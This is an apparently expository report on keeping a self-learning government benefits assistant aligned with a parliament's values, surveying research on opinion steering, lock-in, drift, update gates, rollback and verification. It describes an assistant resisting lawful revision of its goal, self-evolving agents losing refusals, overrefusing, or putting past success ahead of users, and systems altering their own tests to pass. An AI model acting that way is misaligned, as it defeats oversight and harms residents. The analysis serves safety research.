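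The conclusion that influence always does harm also depends partly on the model's assumption that assistants pull people towards the past and teach them nothing. A real assistant could explain a new law or show residents how a rule affects their neighbours, which would raise w. With fast learning, doubling w to 0.1 would bring the gap back to 0.02, the level without an assistant, but with slow learning w would have to rise sixfold. An assistant can also filter what people see of the world. If residents got half their picture of current conditions from the assistant's outdated estimate, the gap of 0.12 would grow to 0.25.

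The simulated population always has the same members, so the model leaves out the young people who replace the old. It describes how individuals revise their values over some years, but is a poor guide to how a society's values change across generations.

### When the system shapes the values it learns from

A self-learning assistant learns from people it has already influenced. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that using AI systems may change the values those systems are meant to follow, for instance by making people more willing to let them act on their own. Residents who once wanted a human to decide every refusal might get used to automated refusals. The assistant's feedback would then show growing acceptance, but not that the assistant had helped to create it.

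The system could change opinions without arguing for anything. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to write or improve social media posts on disputed topics, and told them to preserve the meaning of the original text. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it shifted them towards support on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards opposition. The other models mostly behaved similarly.

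A model's stated opinions predicted these shifts only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but made people's posts about it less favourable. A ministry could therefore survey all its assistant's opinions and still not know which way the assistant shifts the opinions in letters that residents ask it to improve.

Small shifts can add up when people respond to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a standard model in which everyone keeps some of their original opinion and takes the rest from what others appear to think. The AI system edits each opinion before others see it. If everyone starts with the same opinion x₀, opinions settle where

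x = s·x₀ + (1 − s)·(m·x + (1 − m)·ν)

Here s is the weight people give to their original opinion, ν is the position towards which the system edits, and 1 − m is the strength of the editing. Suppose people start at 0.5 and give that opinion a weight of 0.2, while the system moves every text a tenth of the way towards full support. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55, but people's opinions settle at about 0.64, nearly three times as far from the starting point. The system has the same effect as an extra neighbour whom everyone hears and whose opinion never changes. Simulations on data from real social networks also showed this amplification, though they assume that people adopt opinions as the model describes.

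One line of instructions may be enough to produce such a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature of the social network X in which Grok, an AI model, explains users' posts. On abortion, the context Grok supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. The researchers traced the difference to one of the guidelines X had given the model.

#### Fewer ways of saying things

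The evidence also becomes less informative if people's writing grows more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies in which text from language models varied less than human writing and revealed less about its author. College essays written by models, for example, resembled those of affluent applicants and differed less from one another. The review also reports that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and links this to the use of language models. People who never use a model may be affected too, because people tend to match the tone of whoever writes to them.

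The benefits office could also lose information when letters lose their style. The office can learn from a hospital patient's angry, halting letter that she found the form humiliating. If an AI system polishes the letter first, it may keep the facts of her claim but remove the signs of distress. An assistant trained on thousands of these polished letters would represent residents as calmer and more alike than they are.

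AI systems could also weaken minority languages. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, gives the example of Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. If an AI system works badly in Hakka, some speakers may switch to a larger language and write less Hakka for later systems to learn from, so those systems may work badly too. If it writes fluent but standardised Hakka, its output may crowd out local forms. Chang offers these as hypotheses to test and presents no data on Hakka speakers. Better support could also lead people to use the language more.

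#### Evidence for a complete loop

Each of these studies covers part of the loop in which people influence a model and the model influences people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines the whole loop. It defines lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and lasting while the alternatives fade. Lock-in could keep a society at its earlier values, but it could also entrench values that the loop itself has produced.

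They start with a mathematical model in which people estimate some unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and tells an AI system what they believe. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence although it already contains their own views. They count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the system. The group settles on a false belief if

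n × a × b > 1

where n is the number of users, a is the weight the system gives to each user's belief, and b is the weight each user gives to the system's. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1.

A system with more users normally gives each of them less weight, so putting five million residents into this formula doesn't show that lock-in is certain. If the system gives each user a weight of 1/n, the condition becomes b > 1, which means that people trust the system more than they trust themselves. The model also assumes that there is a true answer. That makes sense for the number of fraudulent claims, but not for the right balance between strict deadlines and leniency.

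Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions taken from Reddit debates on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an authority that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions eventually clustered near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the agents that the authority was an expert and had given them no new outside evidence, so the experiment shows how lock-in could happen, but not how likely it is among people.

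The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics and religion were in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as one would expect if the new versions had learned from earlier users and were repeating their ideas to later users. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after such switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

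Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an uncertain guide to their values, since someone who starts asking it about taxes has not stopped caring about religion. The study gives a government reason to look for the loop in its own service, but does not show that the loop has narrowed any society's values.

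### Freeze the target, follow opinion or revise on a schedule?

Suppose the ministry's surveys show that support for lenient deadlines has risen from 40 to 52 per cent since the assistant began work. The country could keep the old target, let the assistant follow opinion continuously, or wait for a scheduled revision.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why neither continuous tracking nor a frozen target is safe. In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. Once he believes in them, it gains 100 points for each further one. Under continuous tracking, the system counts Bob's reactions as they occur, so it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Under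 a frozen target, it goes by his initial preferences and will leave him alone, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned them, it will keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either encouraged the system to influence people in undesirable ways or made it so cautious that, in many situations, it could only do nothing. A country therefore cannot rely on a formula and has to decide, for each part of its target, which of these risks it prefers.

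Freezing the target gives the best protection against panics and rulers who try to change opinion through the assistant. It also makes the source of some changes easy to identify. If the assistant has been defending strict deadlines in its letters, a rise in support for leniency probably comes from the society, because the assistant was arguing against it. If opinion had stayed at 40 per cent, however, the ministry could not have told whether residents still agreed with the old rule or the assistant had kept them from changing their minds.

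Continuous tracking keeps the system's target up to date, but it treats every change in opinion as new information about the society, whatever caused it. An assistant that learned from ratings could lower residents' expectations, receive better ratings for the same service, and record the improvement as a change in their values. To distinguish changes the assistant caused from those it didn't, the ministry needs to know what residents would have thought without the assistant's influence.

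*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using a model of users to predict, before release, how a recommender system would change their preferences. The method compares the prediction with "safe" outcomes, such as the users' initial preferences or those they would develop under random recommendations, and penalises the recommender for moving people away from them. In simulations, users' preferences stayed much closer to the safe outcomes when the recommender was penalised. The method depends on a correct model of how people choose, and somebody has to decide which changes count as safe. Using initial preferences as the standard would also penalise a recommender for helping people change their minds for good reasons.

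A public service can get more direct evidence from an experiment. The ministry could choose a tenth of residents at random and have caseworkers write every letter to them without the assistant, while applying the same rules to their claims. If support for leniency rose from 40 to 46 per cent in this group and from 40 to 52 per cent among everyone else, the assistant would account for about 6 of the 12 points in the larger rise. The true figure could be higher, because residents in the first group also talk to neighbours who use the assistant. The experiment has to begin before the assistant reaches everyone, since the ministry cannot later find people the assistant never influenced.

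Under the third policy, the target stays fixed between revisions, and the assistant may report changes in opinion but not act on them. Before each revision, the ministry repeats the original survey with human interviewers, compares the two groups, and publishes the results for debate. The body with authority over the target then decides whether to change it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects that relying on a fair process replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. This is still an improvement for a single country, because the country already has ways to debate and correct its procedures.

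Under this procedure, parliament can also consider how a change came about. If residents became more lenient because the assistant's letters accurately explained how many hospital patients had missed the deadline, parliament may reasonably accept the change, even though the assistant caused part of it. If they became more lenient because the letters left out the drawbacks of leniency, parliament could correct the letters, inform the public and ask residents again. A tracking system would have adopted the new view in both cases.

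Revising the target on a fixed schedule also has drawbacks. If values changed as fast as opinion did in the American marriage polls, even a revision every four years would come too late to keep the system within a tolerance of 5 points. A pandemic or a war may require an earlier revision. Interest groups would also know when to campaign, and a learning system that predicted easier ratings under a new target would have an incentive to influence the decision. Its training should therefore not reward it for meeting a target that is not yet in force.

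The country can use different policies for different kinds of rules. It could freeze the floor of human rights as far as its constitution allows, let the assistant track minor matters such as forms of address, and leave contested rules such as deadlines to the scheduled revision. For contested rules, slow revision does less harm if the assistant has little influence on residents' views. In the table, weak influence with slow learning leaves people 0.03 behind, while strong influence leaves them 0.04 behind even when the assistant learns five times as fast. An assistant that explains the deadline without defending it would therefore give parliament more time to decide whether to change the deadline.

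## What can hold a learning system to its target?

The ministry wants the assistant to keep learning without drifting from parliament's target until parliament revises it. The ministry can restrict how the weights change, keep adding examples of the right behaviour, control what enters memory, test each update before it takes effect, or undo the update later. Most tests of these safeguards measure refusals of harmful requests, so they give only indirect evidence of whether the safeguards would preserve the values parliament set.

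### Penalties for moving away from a reference version

A reference version is a stored, tested copy of the system. During later training, a program can subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new version moves further from this copy. The system then changes its behaviour only when the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

The reference has to stay the same across updates. Suppose that shifting the assistant's behaviour by x points raises its ratings by 2x, and the penalty is x². The best shift is 1 point, where 2x − x² is greatest. If the penalty measures distance from the stored copy, the assistant stays at 1 point however many updates follow. If it measures distance from the previous version, the assistant can move another point with each update, reaching 50 points after 50 updates.

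Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested three small models that trained themselves without a fixed reference. Over 500 steps, the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 96–99 per cent to about 70–75 per cent, mostly in the first 200 steps. Refusals fell even with the one of the two training methods that discourages large changes from the previous version.

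Their remedy penalises changes in less than 2 per cent of the model's internal features:

1. A tool called a transcoder breaks the activity inside the model into features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text.
2. The researchers run 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections and estimate how much each feature contributes to a refusal. They keep the features that matter in all three collections.
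3. They record how active these features are in the original model.
4. At every training step, the program improves performance on the task while limiting how far the chosen features move from the recorded activity.

The update rule is

θ ← θ + η(g_task − λ·g_anchor)

where g_task is the direction that improves performance, g_anchor is the direction that moves the chosen features away from the original, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty.

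Liu and colleagues report that this preserved safety better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability. They also prove that if the measured change in the features stays below ε, the average probability of a refusal changes by at most C√ε, where C depends on the model. Halving that limit on the refusal change requires cutting ε to a quarter. The proof doesn't show that training will keep the feature change that small.

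The method suits refusals because they resemble one another, which makes the features responsible for them easier to find. The features behind equal treatment are probably harder to find, because equal treatment has no typical wording. Whether an assistant should accept a late claim, for example, can depend on how the office decided similar cases. A penalty for departing from the reference version also preserves that version's faults, so an assistant that was more curt with speakers of the minority language at the start would tend to stay that way.

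### Keeping the society's values in the training data

Training a system well before deployment is not enough unless the training is reinforced afterwards. Extra training before deployment was the only remedy Han and colleagues tested. Its benefit lasted in the bargaining experiment but wore off in mathematics and wherever collusion was easy.

The ministry could instead mix examples of the society's values into every round of learning. Each month, it might train the assistant on a thousand claims that residents have judged, along with the usual letters. This could help prevent forgetting, since each round would exercise the judgement that training on routine letters might otherwise overwrite. In the mathematics experiment, the equivalent would be to include some hard problems in each round.

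There seem to be no direct tests of this idea on a society's values, but two experiments come close. Shao and colleagues gave a model a short course of safety training after its self-training. Its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the original level. A single correction at the end may be too late, though the result doesn't show that correcting the model in every round would work better.

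Zhao and colleagues tried mixing examples in the agents' memory rather than in the data used to train their weights. The agents gathered experience from harmless tasks and 50 harmful ones, and the researchers controlled whether the harmful tasks left records of refusals, successful completions, or both. Records of completions alone made the agents steadily less safe. Records of refusals curbed the rise in unsafe actions, even alongside records of completions, but also led to the needless refusals described earlier. The ministry's thousand claims should therefore include many that the office ought to accept.

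Mixing may also slow drift without stopping it, as mixing in human writing did in Liu and Han's experiment on generated text. An assistant could learn the thousand answers without learning the value behind them, so officials should keep some of the judged claims out of training and use them for tests.

### Limits on memory and tools

The simplest way to limit an assistant that learns through memory is to cap how many notes it can consult at once, because Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe as they retrieved more. No agent recovered without help, and safety was still declining after about 800 steps, so notes also need an expiry date or a regular review.

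Shao and colleagues tried a simpler approach, telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules and to decide independently in the current context. For the workflow that had learned to combine three answers, they added an instruction to consider safety when combining them. The table compares the results with behaviour before learning.

| Remedy and measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy | Share of the loss restored |
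|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories as references: harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memories as references: harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Memories as references: past success put ahead of the user's or organisation's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Safety instruction in the workflow: harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
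| Safety instruction in the workflow: harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt recovered only between a fifth and two fifths of the alignment lost during learning, but it is worth doing because it takes almost no effort.

The same researchers told agents to assess outside software for safety before turning it into a tool. Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code rose from 7.3 to 69.0 per cent for Qwen3-235B, and from 2.7 to 68.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents still accepted nearly a third of these projects. Every project in the test was malicious, so the test did not measure how many harmless ones the agents would have refused.

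Shao and colleagues propose two checks for tools that an agent writes itself, but they did not test either one. A program would scan each tool for known flaws before it enters the library, and another model would check it again when the agent reuses it in a new setting. The second check matters because some tools, like the one for finding names and phone numbers, become unsafe only when the setting changes.

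### A gate for updates

A gate lets an update take effect only if tests show that agreement with the target has not fallen. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a detailed system of this kind and tried it with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks. The tasks were split equally between writing computer code, solving school mathematics problems, and answering questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. A program scored each answer and put the results into a prompt for the next attempt, for up to 20 cycles. The model therefore revised its answers to one task at a time, whereas the benefits assistant would carry lessons from one case to the next.

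The system's Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the model's first answer to the same task. It is a weighted sum of four signals:

- Meaning (weight 0.38). The program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two lists.
- Distribution (0.29). This is the distance between the initial collection of such lists and a recent one.
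- Structure (0.21). The program averages the relative changes in features such as length, number of lines and use of lists.
- Vocabulary (0.12). This measures how much the frequencies of words have changed.

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the index's limit of 0.44 to match people's judgements of drift in a small trial with 18 tasks and 54 observations.

A separate score recorded the share of explicit rules that an answer obeyed. For example, code had to be valid and avoid forbidden software libraries, and answers to factual questions could not contain invented facts or sound too certain. The next prompt listed any broken rules. A run was supposed to stop when the index passed its limit, the rule score fell to zero, quality seemed likely to drop well below its earlier best, or improvement stalled.

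| | Code | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at the start | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.678 |
| Quality at the end | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.704 |
| Relative improvement | 18.3% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| Average Goal Drift Index | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| Rules obeyed | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |

The study cannot show how much the safeguards reduce performance, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the model without them. They report the gain in quality per unit of drift as 0.67 for code and mathematics and 0.60 for truthfulness. These figures don't seem to follow from their own formula, which divides the gain in quality by the drift index. The averages in the table give 0.38 for code, 0.35 for mathematics and 0.07 for truthfulness. Averaging over individual tasks might explain some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain the eightfold gap for truthfulness. On the recalculated figures,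 a gain in truthfulness came with about five times as much drift as an equal gain in code.

It is also unclear how often the gate closed. The researchers count 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each task, but say most runs converged after about eight. Their most practical advice is to stop after five to seven cycles, since most of the improvement came early.

The index would be a poor gate for the benefits office, because it measures changes in text. Suppose the assistant starts refusing late claims from hospital patients and changes only the few words that announce the decision. The changes might be 0.05 in meaning, 0.05 in distribution, 0 in structure and 0.02 in vocabulary, which gives an index of about 0.04. If the assistant instead keeps the right decision but rewrites the letter in plainer words at twice the length, the changes might be 0.25, 0.3, 1 and 0.5, in the same order. The index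 would be 0.45, so the gate would reject the better letter.

### Values that have no automatic checker

The rules in SAHOO worked best where a program could check them. The code and mathematics tasks had no violations, while the truthfulness tasks had 170, 91 of them invented facts. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that many ethical properties are hard to write as explicit rules, and that their index cannot reveal a fault already present in the first answer.

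In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a system can expect to improve if its checker tracks the real goal closely enough to outweigh the errors in both its answers and its checks. A system that does not meet this condition may still improve. A program learning the board game Go can use the rules as a perfect checker, but most open-ended work has nothing like them. When a model judges its own answers, its judgements tend to be about as unreliable as the answers, and self-correction usually fails. Chojecki also warns that a score becomes a worse guide to the real goal as a system optimises for that score.

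He recommends strengthening the checker, for instance with several judges. If each of five judges is wrong about 20 per cent of letters and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If the judges are five copies of one model that share a blind spot, the vote would still be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

A program can check whether the assistant follows some parts of parliament's page. It can look for a diagnosis in a letter about a school place, or submit two claims that are identical except for the name and compare the decisions. SAHOO gives some reason to think that rules that can be checked this way can survive repeated revision. It provides almost no evidence about whether the assistant would keep explaining the law plainly or recognise who needs extra help, because people have to judge those things.

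#### Fresh judgements from residents

The ministry could therefore ask a changing panel of residents to judge the assistant's recent decisions, and use their answers to train it and to reject bad updates. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also kept asking new questions of the members in their firefighting simulation, but those members were simulated, so the study doesn't test whether fresh judgements prevent drift in a real society.

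The time people can spend judging its decisions limits how fast such an assistant can learn. If 200 residents each judge ten decisions a month, the ministry collects 2,000 judgements. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce 144 updates a month, leaving about 14 judgements for each. With one update a month, all 2,000 judgements could inform that update.

Residents may also judge the assistant by standards it has taught them, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that human evaluators can drift too. Some of the panel should therefore be residents who receive letters written by caseworkers without the assistant. The panel still needs to judge the assistant against the target in force. If members only say what they like, and the assistant trains on their answers, the target will change with the panel's preferences without any decision by parliament.

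### Returning to an earlier version

Sahoo and colleagues recommend saving the system at every cycle so that people can restore an earlier version, though they did not test this. Each copy has to include the weights, memory, tools and workflow. If officials restored only the weights, the old model would still read the notes that had misled the newer one.

Restoring an old version also discards what the system has learned since. Das and colleagues compared learning agents with twins that had not learned. In the full record of their tests, going back would have corrected at most 514 failures that occurred only in the learning agents, and brought back 242 that occurred only in the twins. The proportions would differ in an ordinary office, but it should expect losses as well as gains.

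Undoing only the change that did the harm would be better. Das and colleagues criticise earlier work for showing an overall decline without tracing individual failures to the changes that caused them. In the simulated customer service, an official could have deleted the lesson the system drew from the one highly rated refund and kept the rest. This doesn't work for gradual drift in the weights, because there is no single entry to delete.

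A restored assistant will drift again if it receives the same feedback. If biased ratings used up the tolerance in fifty updates, they will probably do so again in the next fifty. Restoring a stored copy also cannot retract letters already sent or undo the months a family spent without a benefit it was owed.

### Would a system protect its own goals?

All these safeguards act on the system from outside, but an older theoretical argument suggests that a sufficiently capable agent might protect its own goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent will want its future self to pursue the same goal, because that makes success more likely. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this holds.

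In one of their models, the agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world and the goal it will have at the next step. Let V(A, B) stand for how well future behaviour aimed at goal B would serve goal A. Behaviour chosen to serve A serves it at least as well as behaviour chosen to serve something else, so

V(A, A) ≥ V(A, B) for every goal B.

An agent that now has goal A, and judges the future by A, cannot gain by adopting B.

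Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it rewrite its goal so that every situation earns full marks. Suppose it expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it leaves the goal alone, and none if it changes the goal, because it would stop trying. An agent that judged the change by its present goal would expect 60 fewer wins, and so would have a reason to avoid it. An agent that judged the change by its new goal would expect full marks in all 100 games, and would make it. An agent that didn't foresee any effect on its play would have no reason to avoid the change, and might make it by accident.

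Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it showed only that at least one optimal way of acting leaves the goal unchanged. They prove that all optimal ways of acting essentially do.

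This gives limited protection against the drift in the experiments, because the theorem concerns changes that an agent chooses. The model does not count ordinary reinforcement learning, where experience alters behaviour by a fixed rule, as self-modification. Training can therefore erode a goal that the system would have had good reason to keep. The argument is more relevant when the assistant itself proposes a change. If the assistant foresaw that dropping the second check would cause wrongful refusals, and judged those refusals by parliament's values, it would keep the check.

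The same inequality creates a problem when parliament revises the target. With the majority's weights from the late-claims example, the assistant scores the strict deadline at 0.8 and the list of exceptions at 0.6. If parliament adopts the exceptions, the assistant expects to lose 0.2 on every claim by the standard of its current goal. It would therefore have a reason to defend the strict deadline in its briefings or to play down a survey that favoured leniency. Everitt and colleagues model only an agent that changes its own goal, so resistance to other people's changes is a small extrapolation from their argument.

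One option is to give the assistant the goal of carrying out whatever target parliament has in force. A lawful revision of the target then doesn't conflict with the assistant's goal, and the assistant still has a reason to resist ratings that would pull it away from the target. But it would have to recognise a valid decision of parliament, and its training would still have to give it no reason to influence the vote.

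### What the assistant may learn

The ministry could prevent drift caused by learning by forbidding the assistant to learn, but residents would get a less useful service. In Das and colleagues' tests, the twins that had not learned completed fewer tasks than the agents that had. A better rule would depend on how many people a change affects and whether they would notice a mistake.

The assistant could freely learn facts about an individual resident, who can read and correct them. It might remember that a pensioner prefers large print, or that a father has already sent his employer's letter. It could also vary the order of its questions and how it addresses people, as long as the decision stays the same.

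Changes that carry over from one resident's case to another's should need approval. They include shared notes, new tools, altered workflows and any retraining of the weights. If the assistant proposes 500 such changes a month and an official spends 20 minutes on each, reviewing them takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Officials would be tempted to approve a steady stream of proposals unread, so the ministry should collect them for a monthly decision.

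Parliament's page and the floor of human rights should stay fixed until the bodies with authority over them decide otherwise. The assistant must also be unable to alter the reference version, the residents' test cases, the logs and the formula that turns feedback into reward, or it could pass its tests by changing them. The second check on refusals should also stay fixed, at least until officials have counted how many wrongful refusals it catches.

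## How can a system that keeps changing be checked?

Every gate and approval in the ministry's plan works only if someone can tell a good version of the assistant from a bad one. The best evidence would be a proof that the assistant meets parliament's target in every situation and after every update. No general method can supply such proofs, so the ministry has to combine a few guarantees with a lot of testing.

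### The limits of proof

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. This applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, such as never sending an unlawful letter.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Suppose a company sells the ministry a checker that it claims can read any program and tell whether it is aligned. Someone could write an assistant that runs the checker on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the assistant sends an unlawful letter, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it sends only lawful ones, so the checker is wrong either way. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but Melo and colleagues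 reply that checking one completely would take a far larger computer.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular one. It also covers only behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that properties of a program's structure, such as having at most 100 internal states, remain decidable. Likewise, an engineer can confirm that the assistant has no connection to police records without predicting what it will write.

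Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network, for example, always finishes because it performs a fixed number of calculations. In principle, someone could then check its answer to every possible input, but in practice there are too many inputs. A letter of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, so the number of possible letters of that length has more than 2,400 digits.

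Their more practical suggestion is a filter. A judge function takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" or "false". If the judge rejects a letter, the filter sends a standard reply that the judge is known to accept, such as "A caseworker will write to you". Every letter that leaves the office then satisfies the judge. This guarantee doesn't depend on the system's weights, so it holds after every update, provided that learning can't alter the filter.

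The guarantee can fail when an agent runs in a loop. An agent that keeps calling the model and using tools may never produce a final output for the judge to examine, so Melo and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on the number of steps. The benefits office would also have to filter each action within the loop, because the assistant could stop a payment long before it writes a letter.

The larger gap is that Melo and colleagues take the judge as given. A judge that sees one case at a time cannot enforce "treat like cases alike", because two decisions can each look reasonable but treat similar cases differently. A filter that sent everyone the standard reply would also pass perfectly, even though it would help nobody.

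### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest test that could show whether a robot shares a person's values. They call a robot aligned within ε if, judged by the person's values, its behaviour from every starting situation is worth at most ε less than the best possible behaviour.

Short tests are possible if the robot always chooses what scores best under one fixed rule, and if that rule is a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues described people's value systems in the same form.

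In the late-claims example, the strict deadline (A) scored 1 on equal treatment and 0 on help, the lenient rule (B) scored 0 and 1, and the list of exceptions (C) scored 0.6 on both. If the assistant gives equal treatment a weight of w and help a weight of 1 − w, then preferring C to A means w is below 0.6, and preferring A to B means w is above 0.5. These two preferences also determine some that it was never asked about. A new rule that scored 0.9 on equal treatment and 0.3 on help would total 0.3 + 0.6w. That is more than 0.6 because w is above 0.5, and C totals 0.6 for any w, so the assistant must prefer the new rule to C.

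In general, each answer rules out some weights, and the test needs only the questions that rule out something new. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot must cross an island without entering the water. Two questions can verify any robot that meets the assumptions: whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over land, and whether it prefers land to water. In a driving simulation, one test achieved perfect accuracy with six questions, selected from 100 that a simulated person had answered. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

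A language model breaks these assumptions in several ways:

- It has no single known scoring rule, and its answers can change with the wording of a question.
- Nobody knows whether its internal features match the tester's. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as a neural network's inner layers, and that an approximate match may still give a useful test.
- The preferences it states may differ from what it does. Observing its actions doesn't give certainty either, because it might act differently the next time the same situation comes up.

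When a self-learning system passes a test, the result also applies only to the version that was tested. The ministry can still apply the principle behind the short tests by choosing cases that an assistant with the wrong values would decide differently. It would learn very little about the assistant's values from a thousand routine parking fines.

### How much a clean record proves

Without a known scoring rule, the ministry has to test a sample of cases and estimate how often the assistant fails. Suppose it draws 300 cases at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0099, so the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When a sample contains no failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

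The result holds only for situations like those tested, and only if the tests are independent. If the 300 cases were ten claims in thirty wordings each, they might provide little more evidence than ten tests, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 26 per cent. A random sample may also include too few cases from minorities. If speakers of a minority language bring 2 per cent of the cases, a sample of 300 includes about six of theirs, and passing all six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. The ministry therefore needs a separate sample of about 300 cases for every group it wants to protect equally well.

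Testing is also a poor way to rule out rare disasters. It would take about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 cases. To guard against such disasters, the ministry should rely on filters and restricted access wherever it can.

### Testing a hundred updates

Each update of a self-learning system needs a new test, and false alarms accumulate. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound updates. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 sound updates is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. An office that shut down its assistant at every alarm would do so needlessly about five times over those 100 updates, and its staff would soon learn to ignore alarms.

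Harmful updates can also pass by luck. According to *PACE* (2026), self-evolving agents almost always accept any change that scores higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. If the assistant proposed 100 changes that made no difference, and the ministry compared each with the current version on fresh cases, nearly half would score higher by chance alone. Slightly harmful changes would often pass the same way.

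A stricter gate treats each update as unacceptable until the evidence shows otherwise, and limits the probability of ever approving a bad one. For exactly 100 updates, the ministry could divide a total allowance of 5 per cent into 100 equal parts. But a system that keeps learning has no last update. *SGM* (2025) describes a gate for this situation, in which one option is to give update number k an allowance of

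δ / (k(k + 1))

where δ is the total allowance. If δ is 5 per cent, the first update gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the hundredth 0.0005 per cent, and the sum never exceeds 5 per cent. The price is that later updates need stronger evidence. By the standard formula for comparing averages, the hundredth test needs about three and a half times as many cases as the first to have the same 80 per cent chance of recognising a real improvement.

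Officials may also want to look at the results before a test ends. With an ordinary test, checking after every case and stopping when the results look favourable raises the error rate. *PACE* therefore uses an "anytime-valid" test, whose error rate does not rise however often someone checks the results.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a test of this kind with a shrinking allowance. It also tries to correct for the fact that an update can change the cases on which people later judge it. For example, if the assistant's letters became discouraging, people with complicated claims might give up. The remaining claims would be easier, so the assistant would seem more accurate. The ministry should therefore count abandoned claims too. The paper does not claim to prove the whole scheme safe, because a system that proposes its own changes may exploit any weakness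 in the test.

#### Using the same questions again

Good test cases are expensive, so the ministry will be tempted to reuse them. But a developer who sees detailed results can gradually fit the software to the test, even without meaning to. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team that included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), studied this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*.

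Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. The next proposal can then depend only on the earlier passes and failures, so ten updates involve at most 1,023 possible tests, and a statistical correction can allow for all of them. Dividing the error allowance equally among so many tests would block many good updates, so the researchers carry over the allowance of each approved update to later ones and account for how similar the updates are. In their experiments, this method approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while still controlling errors.

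#### Small losses that pass every time

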